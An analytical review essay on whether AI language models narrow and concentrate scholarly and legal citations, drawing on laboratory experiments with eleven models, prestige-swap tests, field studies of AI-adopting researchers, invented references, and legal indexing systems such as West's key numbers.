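The most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of a model's citations. The higher figure is close to the maximum, because it amounts to about 30 citations for each of the twelve papers, and an average paper appeared on the lists only about 30 times. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, whereas random choice never left more than one uncited in 4,000 simulations.

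The researchers then compared the models' preferences, measured as how much more or less often each model cited a paper than the baseline. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, and a single pattern of likes and dislikes accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation in preferences across all eleven models. Which company had developed the models made little difference, with average correlations of 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. All eleven models cited the same 2.5% of the papers they saw in a given panel. If they chose independently, all eleven would cite the same paper only about once in 200,000 times.

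These preferences were stable, although individual reference lists varied. When GPT-5 mini repeated the tasks with the same panels, a new list shared only about seven of its ten references with the old one, but the model's preferences across all 120 tasks correlated at 0.97 with its earlier ones. Variation between runs therefore doesn't prevent concentration, because the model can still favor the same papers on average.

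### Why concentration and overlap are the same thing here

A paper's citation count determines how many pairs of lists share it, so HHI, the measure of concentration, rises with overlap. Alemohammad and colleagues turn this into an exact relation, averaged over random panels:

$$\text{HHI} - \text{HHI}_0 = \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{p<q}\left(o_{pq} - \frac{k_p k_q}{N}\right)$$

Here $\text{HHI}_0$ is the baseline value, $K$ is the total number of citations and $N$ is the number of papers. Lists $p$ and $q$ have $k_p$ and $k_q$ references and share $o_{pq}$ of them. The overlap expected by chance is $k_p k_q/N$, so the sum is the total excess overlap.

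Two lists of ten references should share only 10 × 10/120 = 0.83 references by chance, because two panels have just 7.5 papers in common on average. For an average model, two lists shared about 1.33. Over all 7,140 pairs of lists, that extra half a reference per pair raises HHI, the measure of concentration, from 0.0091 to about 0.0141. Concentration and homogenization should therefore count as one finding in this experiment.

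### What mixing models can achieve

Authors who use different models will have less similar reference lists, but the lists will still overlap where the models tend to choose the same papers. Two lists from the same model also overlap because of tendencies specific to that model. As authors use more models, fewer pairs of lists come from the same model, so this extra overlap shrinks towards zero, while the overlap from shared tendencies remains.

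Dividing the tasks evenly among all eleven models reduced the excess overlap from 0.496 to 0.356 references per pair, or 28%. The researchers also searched for the best mixture of models, using half of the tasks to choose it and the other half to test it. The mixture they chose still had about 55% of an average model's excess overlap, with a confidence interval of 49% to 61%.

The variety of models contributed little even to this improvement. When the researchers optimised the mixture on all the tasks, it included only the three least concentrated of the eleven models. The best single model alone reduced the excess to 60%. The models closest to the baseline were also the oldest and smallest, so authors who want to spread their citations this way may have to use a weaker assistant.

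### What the models respond to

The models' training data may have included these papers, along with evidence of how often people cite them. If the models recognised a paper by its wording, rewriting it should change their choices. Each of the eleven models rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini repeated the tasks with each version. The researchers checked that each version kept the same content and a similar length but reused almost no five-word sequences from the original, and four versions passed. With these four, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with its original preferences, after a correction for noise.

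In another test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different entry but left each entry's invented surname, year and places in the panels unchanged. The preferences moved with the text. The content of titles and abstracts explained about 89% of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini cited different papers. The invented surname and year explained another 5%, mostly because of the surname, even though surnames were assigned at random.

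The models seemed to choose papers on core methods more often than papers on applications. Alemohammad and colleagues scored each paper for words such as "teacher" and "student", the usual terms for the large and small models, and subtracted a score for words such as "speech" and "medical". This index had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' shared preferences. The researchers designed the index after seeing the results, so it describes those preferences only roughly.

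Rewriting does not rule out memory, because a model could still recognise a familiar idea in new words. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned the field's citation habits or developed similar criteria for a citable paper. Comparing the models' preferences with the papers' real citation counts would help distinguish these explanations.

### When models choose from their own writing

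The researchers also tested what happens when model-written papers enter the literature. Eight models from OpenAI and Google repeated the tasks for 12 rounds, and the 120 papers written in each round joined the pool for the next. The researchers left out the Claude models because they could not keep to the limit of ten citations. By the last round the pool held 1,440 papers, and a panel of 30 papers contained an average of 2.4 real ones.

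In the first round, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times it appeared. By the last round, the rate had risen to 63%, and one model reached 92%. Random choice would have kept the rate at about 32%. But real papers appeared so rarely in the last round that their share of all citations had fallen from 100% to about 16%.

Competition between real papers explains part of the rise. If a model prefers real papers, each one is more likely to be cited in a panel with few others. Chance put more real papers in some panels than in others, which allowed a test of this within a single round. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper in a panel reduced another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The effect was in the same direction in all eight models but was too small to be statistically significant in two.

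Other changes may have contributed, since the models also cited later generations of model-written papers less often than the first. A preference for real papers may be justified, because the model-written papers reported no new research. Citations never affected which papers appeared in later panels, so the experiment did not test the ranking feedback loop.

Citations remained more concentrated than the baseline in every round, but the models agreed much less about the generated papers (a correlation of 0.20 between models) than about the real ones (0.68). The models' agreement may therefore depend partly on what they learned about the real literature in training.

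### Could the shared preference be sound judgement?

The result depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, which left little room to favour some over others, and their choices were no more concentrated than the baseline. Real authors must also be selective, since a paper with room for 35 references may have thousands of candidates, but the experiment doesn't show how tight the limit must be before concentration appears.

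A more serious limitation is that every task had the same topic. If 120 people each reviewed knowledge distillation in ten references, they would have good reason to cite many of the same papers. The candidate papers also differed in relevance, and a sensible reviewer might always leave out the one about lifelong learning in Minecraft and the one about agile flight in cluttered environments.

Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the tasks to eight researchers who knew the field, to test whether competent readers would choose the same papers as the models. The experts only selected papers, so the models repeated these tasks without writing a review.

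| Who chose, on the same 53 tasks | Citations to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Models writing a review | 24.5% to 31.9% | 8 to 26 |
| Models only listing papers | 22.9% to 34.5% | 6 to 53 |

The baseline is higher than before because luck matters more when there are fewer tasks. The experts' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The researchers estimate that the test would have detected any shared preferences among the experts that were more than 7.5% as strong as an average model's.

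This result is hard to interpret. One expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, and that person's choices alone also looked random, so eight people's strong but different tastes cancelling each other out can't be the whole explanation. The main expert may have built a different argument from each panel, which would spread citations for good reasons. But someone who clicked through the lists without much thought would have produced similar data. The experts' choices correlated weakly (0.26) with the index of core-method words, so they may have leaned in the same direction as the models.

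Human judges also often disagree in real assessments of research. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) reports that in the United Kingdom's national research assessment, assessors in different subject areas gave the same article the same score on a four-point scale 58.9% of the time. Merging the two lowest scores barely changed this figure. This suggests that most articles got one of the top two scores, in which case chance could explain much of the agreement.

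Whether models agree "too much" also depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examined how often models get the same multiple-choice questions right or wrong. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once the baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Similarly, a baseline that allowed for some papers suiting the topic better than others would account for much of the agreement in the citation experiment.

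However, Jo and colleagues also found that such a baseline can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement vanished, because any question that all these models did badly on looked like a difficult question. The excess reappeared as they added other companies' models. If all eleven models in the citation experiment favour certain papers, we can't tell from their choices alone whether those papers are better.

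Models from different companies do not provide independent opinions either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This measure exaggerates the similarity, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had any real opinion. Still, agreement among three models on a paper should count for less than agreement among three independent reviewers.

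The models' shared preference probably reflects relevance in part, since the papers they favoured were central to the topic. But all 120 papers had at least 50 citations, so human authors had found uses even for those that a model never cited. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, a ranking can serve each user well and still harm the group when everyone relies on it.

### Swapping the signs of prestige

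In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues kept titles and abstracts fixed and changed the details that signal prestige. They wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and asked eight models to recommend one of ten candidate papers for each question. The models were shown each paper's abstract, year, citation count and venue (journal or conference), along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

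The swap test exchanged these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. One pair was a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations and a paper from a little-known outlet with 60. The boost test gave middle-ranking papers an elite venue, famous institutions, high h-indices and three to five times their real citations.

| Model | Recommendation changed after swap | Changed after boost |
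|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Five small open models | 33.2% to 63.2% | 14.0% to 35.4% |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% |

Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran on their default settings, which include some randomness. A model might recommend a different paper when asked the same question twice, and the comparison does not separate such changes from the effect of prestige.

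The totals give a safer estimate because random changes should mostly cancel out. Papers that really had high prestige received 52.1% of recommendations with their true details and 32.5% after the swap, so the swap itself must have changed roughly 20% of recommendations or more. The share going to low-prestige papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

It is less clear whether individual changes favored prestige. After the boost, 68.2% of changed recommendations moved to a paper with more apparent prestige, but after the swap only 40.9% did, which does not fit the idea that models simply follow prestige. Jinadu and colleagues think the swap scattered choices across the list. The models chose boosted papers 27.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 25.6% expected by chance, and the three most advanced models chose them slightly less often than chance. Prestige may help a paper mainly when the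 strongest competing papers lose prestige.

The share of recommendations affected by the swap also varied by topic, from 15.7% for attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation. It was 44.2% for knowledge distillation, the topic that Alemohammad and colleagues used.

### Which details matter

Jinadu and colleagues ran a separate pilot to compare signs of prestige. The models chose among ten entries with the same title and abstract but different prestige details. Venue had the most influence, followed by the authors' median h-index, their highest h-index and the citation count. Institution had almost no influence. This ranking is tentative because the pilot used only three small models, and the prestige details together explained very little of the models' choices.

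*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also found that the venue's name affects which of two papers with the same content a model selects. Some of this preference was reasonable, since the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health but 19% when it was computer vision. When the twelve models had strong preferences, they tended to rank sources similarly, so prestige could make different models' choices more alike as well as more concentrated.

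The gender of authors' names can also affect which papers a model chooses. *Who Gets Cited?* gave four models lists of real references with invented male or female author names and asked them to pick the most relevant. GPT-4o favoured papers with men's names when the list had unequal numbers of men's and women's names, but showed no significant bias when the numbers were equal. The other three models did not consistently favour either gender, though the two Claude models often favoured whichever gender was in the majority.

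### Telling models to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues compared two instructions with a neutral request. The mild instruction told models to judge papers on technical merit and relevance, and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one was more emphatic and also told them to disregard venues.

| Instruction | Recommendation changed after swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
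|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction made little difference overall, though the three most advanced models changed their recommendations 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points more often with it. Each model's increase could be chance, but the combined increase was statistically significant. The strong instruction reduced changes in all eight models. Its emphasis may not be the reason, because the mild instruction never mentioned venue, the most influential detail in the pilot.

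Neither instruction did much to reduce the effect of boosted details. The rate of changed recommendations in the boost test fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%, as expected if many of those changes were random. Khan and colleagues also had little success telling models to disregard their preferences for particular sources, and instructions reduced gender bias only modestly in *Who Gets Cited?*.

The instructions affected models' explanations more than their recommendations. The strong instruction reduced the share of explanations mentioning prestige by 24 percentage points and the share of changed recommendations by 13 points. A user who checks a model's explanation for prestige bias will therefore often miss it.

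### What each design isolates

A developer could make such instructions unnecessary by removing prestige details before the model sees the papers. Alemohammad and colleagues did almost this, and citations still concentrated on the same papers. Their design isolates the effect of a paper's subject, while the swap test isolates the effect of its authors, venue and citation count. Hiding these details could help good papers from little-known authors and venues, but not papers on subjects the models tend to pass over.

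The results can't show which effect is larger, because one experiment measured citations across many reviews of a single topic and the other measured single recommendations for many specific questions. Two models in the swap experiment recommended the same paper 43.9% of the time, compared with about 10% for random choice, and the three most advanced models agreed with each other 61% to 63% of the time. But a specific question may have only one clearly relevant paper among the ten candidates, so this agreement is weaker evidence of shared preferences than the agreement between general reviews.

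The two effects could also develop differently over time. A preference for prestige can reinforce itself, as ranking by citations does, because being cited can add to a paper's prestige. A preference for content lacks this feedback because being cited doesn't change a paper's abstract, but it could still grow if later models learn from a literature that earlier models helped to choose.

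## Do researchers who use AI cite a narrower literature?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a large study of what researchers read and cite, found that people who began using AI turned to slightly newer and less cited work. The study tracked changes in what readers opened after an AI search tool appeared, and in what authors cited after their writing began to show signs of AI use. The laboratory tests suggest nearly the opposite, that researchers who rely on language models should cite more famous papers, and more of the same ones.

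### What Bing's users opened

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which added OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, each with an ID for the reader and the site they came from. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in reading after the launch among people arriving from Bing with the change among people arriving from Google.

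After the launch, readers from Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to readers from Google. The median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, and those works had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find relevant passages deep inside a long text, which would explain the increase in books.

The records don't distinguish Bing users who used the chatbot from those who used the ordinary search box. Many probably used the search box, so the effect on chatbot users may be larger than these figures. But Bing Chat appeared when many people were curious about language models, and papers on that subject were new and had few citations. If Bing's users asked about AI more often than Google's users did, they would have opened newer papers whatever the chatbot recommended. Opening a paper is also very different from citing it,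 and many arXiv readers never publish.

### What authors cited

Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors using 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The data don't record who used AI, so the researchers built a detector. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

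An author counted as an AI adopter from their first flagged abstract. The researchers compared the references in each adopter's papers before and after that date, quarter by quarter, and subtracted the change among similar authors whose abstracts the detector never flagged.

| Repository | Citations to books | Median age of references | How highly cited the references were |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 14.1% more | 0.436 years younger | 4.29% less |
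| bioRxiv | 7.81% more | 0.222 years younger | 0.80% less |
| SSRN | 2.50% more (not significant) | 0.422 years younger | 0.92% less (not significant) |
| All three | 11.9% more | 0.379 years younger | 2.34% less |

These are small changes. The cited works are about four and a half months younger, which may explain why they have fewer citations, since newer works have had less time to collect them. If a typical reference is ten years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, replacing it with an equally popular work that is 0.379 years younger would lower its citation count by about 3.8%. That is more than the 2.34% fall that Kusumegi and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, because citations don't arrive steadily, but adopters may have been citing works that were as heavily cited for their age as before. Algaba and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of GPT-4o's reference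 lists by comparing each work with others from the same field and year.

The result is evidence against the strong version of the worry, that AI pushes researchers towards old classics. If it had done so here, these authors' references should have become older and more highly cited.

### A fault in the date of adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues also reported that adopters went on to post 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that the original study's definition of adoption can produce such an increase by itself.

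If the detector flags each paper with probability $p$, the chance that it flags at least one of the $n$ papers an author posts in a month is

$$q(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 10%, a month with one paper has a 10% chance of becoming the adoption date, and a month with four papers has a 34% chance, so busy months are more likely to become adoption dates. The months before adoption must contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be months when the author posted little or nothing. The months after adoption don't have to meet this condition. Output therefore appears to rise after "adoption" even if the author has changed nothing.

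Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the AI detector with flags that had nothing to do with AI:

- When they flagged 20% of papers at random, output appeared to rise by about 36%.
- When they flagged abstracts containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the average apparent rise was about 45%, compared with 43% for the real detector.
- When they used the real detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, output still appeared to rise by about 12%.

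Renault and colleagues claim only that this design can't show an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. They did not test the results on references, so it is unclear from their work how far the problem extends.

The age of an author's references is an average, so it does not change just because the author posts more papers, and random flags would leave it unchanged. The book result could be more vulnerable, since an author who seems to write more papers will also seem to cite more books unless the analysis adjusts for the number of references. But the reported increase in books was only 11.9%, far smaller than the increase in output, so the false rise in output probably did not raise the book count by the same proportion.

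The real detector does not flag papers at random, which could also distort the age result. Suppose an author always writes half their papers on a fast-moving subject, where references average 6 years old, and half on a slower one, where they average 10. Suppose also that the detector flags 30% of the papers on the fast-moving subject and 10% of the others, because the two subjects are usually worded differently. Before adoption, the author has only unflagged papers, and their references average 8.25 years old. Afterwards, the author has both flagged and unflagged papers, and the average is 8 years. The references appear to have become a quarter of a year younger, which is two-thirds of the reported effect, even though the author's habits never changed.

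Some evidence suggests that AI detectors pick out certain kinds of paper. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, applied a similar detector to about two million biomedical articles and compared papers by the same author in the same field. Papers with more AI-like prose already drew on a wider range of fields in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This makes a similar bias in Kusumegi and colleagues' figures plausible but does not show that there was one, because Yan and Ni measured the range of fields cited, not the age of the cited work. Running the pre-ChatGPT test on references instead of output would check for this bias directly.

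None of this applies to the Bing comparison, which used no detector. It relied on the date of Microsoft's launch, which was the same for every reader, regardless of how much they read or wrote.

### Authors who already cited differently

People who take up AI early may already have different reading habits from people who don't. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (Chen, He and colleagues, November 2026) examined this in 71,133 authors who had published as first author every year from 2023 to 2026. The researchers used factors such as field, country and career stage to predict what share of each author's abstracts a detector would flag for signs of AI use, and compared this with the actual share. They then compared authors who had fewer flagged abstracts than predicted in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 with those who had at least as many as predicted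 in both periods.

Researchers with few signs of AI use already cited a narrower range of work before 2023. Their references were older, came from fewer subfields, and more often included works they had cited before.

| Adjusted figures | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of references, few signs of AI use | 10.50 years | 10.60 years |
| Average age of references, more signs of AI use | 9.75 years | 9.01 years |
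| Gap in share of references reused from earlier papers | 3.24 percentage points | 7.95 percentage points |

The original gap in reference age, 0.75 years, is about twice the effect that Kusumegi and colleagues attribute to adoption. Comparing adopters with everyone else would therefore have shown younger references among adopters even if AI had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues instead compared each author with their own past, which removes any constant difference between authors but not one that was already growing.

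The gap did grow after 2023, mostly because the authors with more signs of AI use began citing newer work. AI may have helped them find it. But researchers who like new tools may also like new subjects, and an author who changes subject will cite newer papers and fewer of the ones they used to cite, with or without AI. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they grouped authors by signs of AI use in their later writing.

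Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found much the same pattern in the subjects scientists publish on. They matched authors with strong signs of AI-assisted writing to authors with weak signs by field, career stage, country group and productivity. Those with strong signs had worked across more fields before 2023, and the difference widened afterwards. Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", but accept that the data can't show that AI caused the reinforcement.

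The figures for all 775,323 scientists in the study, whether or not they used AI, also show no general narrowing of subjects. In 2025, 37.4% of references went to work outside the citing paper's own field, a share 6.1% higher than expected from the earlier trend. In the major fields, papers became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics after 2022. But most of the scientists worked in or near biomedicine, and researchers in a field can cover many topics while still citing only a few papers on each.

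### The range of references in AI-assisted papers

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with and without signs of AI-assisted writing in health informatics, which applies computing to medical information. The sample of 69,209 papers included some from before ChatGPT. Papers with these signs had longer reference lists that covered more varied topics, but the papers themselves dealt with fewer topics and stayed closer to the centre of those topics.

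A longer reference list has room for more topics, so length may explain part of the variety. The comparison was also between different papers by different authors. The AI-assisted papers more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries, who may have had different reading habits before they used AI. Feng and colleagues add that a varied list can include references that barely relate to the argument.

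Yan and Ni found that the link between AI-like prose and a wide range of references weakened by nearly two-thirds between 2021 and 2024. They suggest that AI may help authors combine sources close to their own subject without leading them to more distant ones.

The link between AI-like prose and wide-ranging references could also have weakened without any change in what researchers cited. In 2021, the detector could pick up little besides writing style, and the style it scored highly was more common in papers with wide-ranging references. Once researchers of all kinds used AI to polish their prose, a high score became a weaker sign of what kind of paper it was. In 2024, papers with more AI-like prose still cited a somewhat wider range of fields, but the difference was smaller than before.

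The evidence on countries is thinner. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that citations between countries in computer science clustered more tightly within world regions after ChatGPT's release. The study compared the whole field before and after the release, so other changes in those years could be responsible.

### Invented references and prominent authors

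Invented references are a clearer sign of AI use than an abstract's wording, because authors rarely make up a paper themselves. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for them among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Several of these researchers also worked on the Bing study, but some of this paper's results point in the opposite direction.

Databases have always failed to match some references because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI. They estimated that, by August 2025, AI had invented 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

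Some invented references name real researchers as authors. These researchers had published 68.8% more papers and had 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This fits the laboratory finding that models recall famous work best.

Zhao and colleagues then examined the real references in papers that also contained invented ones, reasoning that a model had probably suggested some of these too. The researchers cited in these real references also tended to be more productive and more highly cited than those cited in papers from the same field and month with reference lists of the same length.

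They call this evidence suggestive, and its obvious weakness is that people who cite invented papers are not typical researchers. On arXiv, these people had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than researchers who wrote similar papers, and newcomers may cite well-known names because those are the only ones they know. The result also concerns how prominent the cited authors are, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues measured how often others had cited the works. Both results could be right if careless users accept most of what a model suggests and other researchers are more selective.

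### AI as a research method

The study by Hao and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026, concerns papers that use AI to do the research, for instance to classify medical scans with a neural network. It does not measure literature recommendation, though readers could easily think it does because its title says that AI contracts science's focus. The study counts papers that use AI in their methods, regardless of how their references were found, so a paper with no AI in its methods does not count even if a chatbot chose all its references.

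Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its decisions against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers among 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The papers were published between 1980 and 2025, and most of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

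The AI-using papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Hao and colleagues also measured "follow-on engagement", or how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. In about 9% of the 590 million pairs they sampled, one paper cited the other. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI-using research. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on the same popular paper but take little notice of each other.

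Some of those researchers may be repeating each other's work. Pairs that did not cite each other were usually further apart in subject than pairs that did, but the closest pairs without a citation were more similar than the closest pairs with one.

Hao and colleagues think the narrowing occurs because AI methods need a lot of data, which draws researchers to problems where data already exist. AI use across topics was related to how much data was available, but hardly at all to funding or to how much attention a topic had received before.

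*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports the finding on topics, using a separate method and over 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. The study used a language model to distinguish abstracts that report using AI from those that only discuss it. Research using AI was concentrated on fewer topics, and it cited computer science more often, but not other outside fields.

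AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, instead moved basic research towards less-studied proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. They found no such shift in early drug development. This exception is consistent with Hao and colleagues' explanation, because AlphaFold supplied data for the proteins that had lacked it.

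Research methods can affect what people cite by changing which problems they study. If more scientists work on the same data-rich problems, their reference lists will overlap more, whatever search tool they use. Anyone who finds growing overlap between AI users' references therefore needs to check whether those users also moved to the same subjects.

### Why the field and laboratory results differ

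Part of the conflict disappears when we distinguish how famous the cited works are from how concentrated the citations are. Suppose four researchers each cite two older papers, all different, and each paper has 100 citations. After they start using the same assistant, all four instead cite the same two new papers, which have 20 citations each. The average citation count of their references falls from 100 to 20, and the references become younger. By Kusumegi and colleagues' measures, the researchers now cite more widely. But their citations are also more concentrated, with HHI, the measure of concentration, rising from 0.125 to 0.5.

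Alemohammad and colleagues found that models concentrate their citations on the same papers. None of these field studies contradicts that result, because none compared AI users' reference lists with one another. Chen and colleagues measured how widely each author cites, and Feng and colleagues measured how widely each paper does, but the range of work cited by a group can shrink even as every author's range grows. Authors with more signs of AI use also reused a smaller share of their earlier references. This may reflect broader reading, but their reference lists could still become more alike if they all replaced different earlier references with the same new papers.

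Chen and colleagues propose giving randomly chosen researchers AI assistance with comparable writing tasks and recording which sources they consult and cite. Such an experiment could also measure how much the participants' sources overlap.

Tests in which models wrote references from memory are harder to reconcile with the field results, because they did find a preference for famous works. Authors' editing could explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references, but only 0.39% of references on arXiv are invented. If authors had copied models' lists unchecked, even the lowest of those rates would mean that models supplied at most about 2% of all references there. So authors either take few references from models, discard most of the invented ones, or use newer tools that invent fewer. If they take few,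 models' preferences would have little influence on what the literature cites. If they only delete the invented references, mostly well-known papers remain, so anyone who ends up with less famous ones must have added some from elsewhere.

Many of the "adopters" may not have used AI to find literature. Detectors flag AI-like prose, and an author can choose every reference themselves and then have a chatbot correct their English. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) compared a detector's results with authors' own statements about AI use in economics working papers. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. Of the disclosures detailed enough to classify, four in five mentioned tasks beyond writing, such as coding, data work or analysis. AI-like prose is still some evidence of wider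 AI use. Zheng and colleagues mention a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information.

Searching also gives a model access to papers it could not have recalled. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that 28 of the 262 references in Asta's first set of reports had no citations, while 56 had more than 100. A model working from memory would be unlikely to name 28 real papers that nobody had cited. Bing Chat could search the web too, so the finding that its users read newer and less cited papers does not contradict the tests of memory. This evidence covers only two tools, and a search engine that ranks papers by citations could restore the preference for famous work.

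Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before deep research agents came into wide use. Invented references began their steepest rise at about that time, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that authors had started letting these agents generate citations. Kusumegi and colleagues' comparison of authors may therefore mostly describe a period when researchers used AI to improve their prose. Part of the pattern has lasted, since Chen and colleagues' data run to September 2026 and authors with more signs of AI use were still citing newer work from more subfields. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how highly cited those references were, the point on which field and laboratory results disagree most.

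## Do legal research tools narrow the cases lawyers and judges cite?

Lawyers have to cite some cases. In common-law countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States, decisions of higher courts bind the courts below them. Once a supreme court has settled a question, lawyers on both sides of a lower-court case that raises the same question should cite that decision. A lawyer who overlooks a binding case can lose the dispute, while a scientist who overlooks a famous paper may only face a reviewer's criticism. For this reason, the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart treats knowing something about search algorithms as part of a lawyer's ethical duty to do competent research.

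Some citation concentration is therefore a sign that the legal system is working. If ten judges answer the same question in the same way, their judgments will share references, and people can predict what the eleventh judge will decide. Concentration is harder to justify when no decision binds the court. A judge in one American state can then choose among decisions from other states, which matter only to the extent that their reasoning is persuasive. Research tools could narrow citation more in these cases.

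Many court decisions have little influence beyond the dispute they settled. Chang and Miller (2024) found in *Decay of Precedent* that later courts had never cited 10% of the published opinions in their sample. Search tools may not be the reason, since an opinion that applies settled law to unusual facts may give later courts little reason to cite it.

### Headnotes and key numbers

Law reports print cases roughly in the order courts decide them, so lawyers need an index to find the ones on a given subject. The publisher West built the best-known American index in the 1890s. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case, and file each one under a topic and a "key number". A lawyer who has found one useful case can look up its key numbers in West's digest to find other cases that the editors filed under the same numbers.

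*The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research* (Custer, 2010) discusses an example from Daniel Dabney, a defender of the system. Someone buys a dog and then finds that it has mange. Dabney expected a lawyer to think of an implied warranty, a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale, and to look in the digest under "Sales" and then "Warranties". Custer thought of dogs first, and West's index of descriptive words led to a key number for dogs as property. Two lawyers with the same client could therefore start from different cases.

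Delgado and Stefancic (1989), in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, argued that West's digest, the Library of Congress subject headings and the Index to Legal Periodicals steer lawyers back to the same ideas. These indexing systems make research easier, they wrote, but confine it to "predetermined channels", so lawyers rarely come across a truly new idea and find legal reform hard even to imagine.

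West's method shows how this could happen. Its editors create headings only for ideas that already appear in cases. A lawyer whose argument no court has considered will find no heading for it, and may recast the client's problem as one the index covers. If the judge decides the case on those terms, the editors will file it under the existing heading, where the next lawyer will find it. This resembles the ranking feedback loop, except that it reinforces categories instead of citation counts.

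Dabney agreed that an idea without a key number becomes "an unthinkable thought", but attributed any conservative bias to case law itself, which is backward-looking by design. Custer found these claims inconsistent, because if the index includes every idea in the cases, it can't make any of them unthinkable by leaving them out.

Others doubted that digests shape legal thinking at all. Peter Schanck argued this in 1990, and Custer tested the argument by surveying lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas, whose answers supported Schanck. But the survey covered only one county, and lawyers can't easily tell whether an index kept them from having an idea.

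### Keyword search and the old index

Lexis, the first online legal database, opened to the public in 1973. Lawyers could search the full text of judgments for any word, without going through an editor's categories. Mart (2017) writes in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* that this freedom "was supposed to unmoor the law from its structure".

Keyword search can also miss cases because judges word the same idea differently. When Custer searched Westlaw, West's online database, for "chattel sales" (sales of movable property), the phrase appeared only six times, but "sale of chattel" returned almost 3,000 documents.

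The databases also kept the old indexes. Sokkar Harker (2021), in *Invisible Hands and the Triple Helix Dilemma*, points out that Westlaw's algorithm uses key numbers, headnotes and the citation links between cases. A lawyer who has never opened a digest may therefore get results that depend on the digest's categories.

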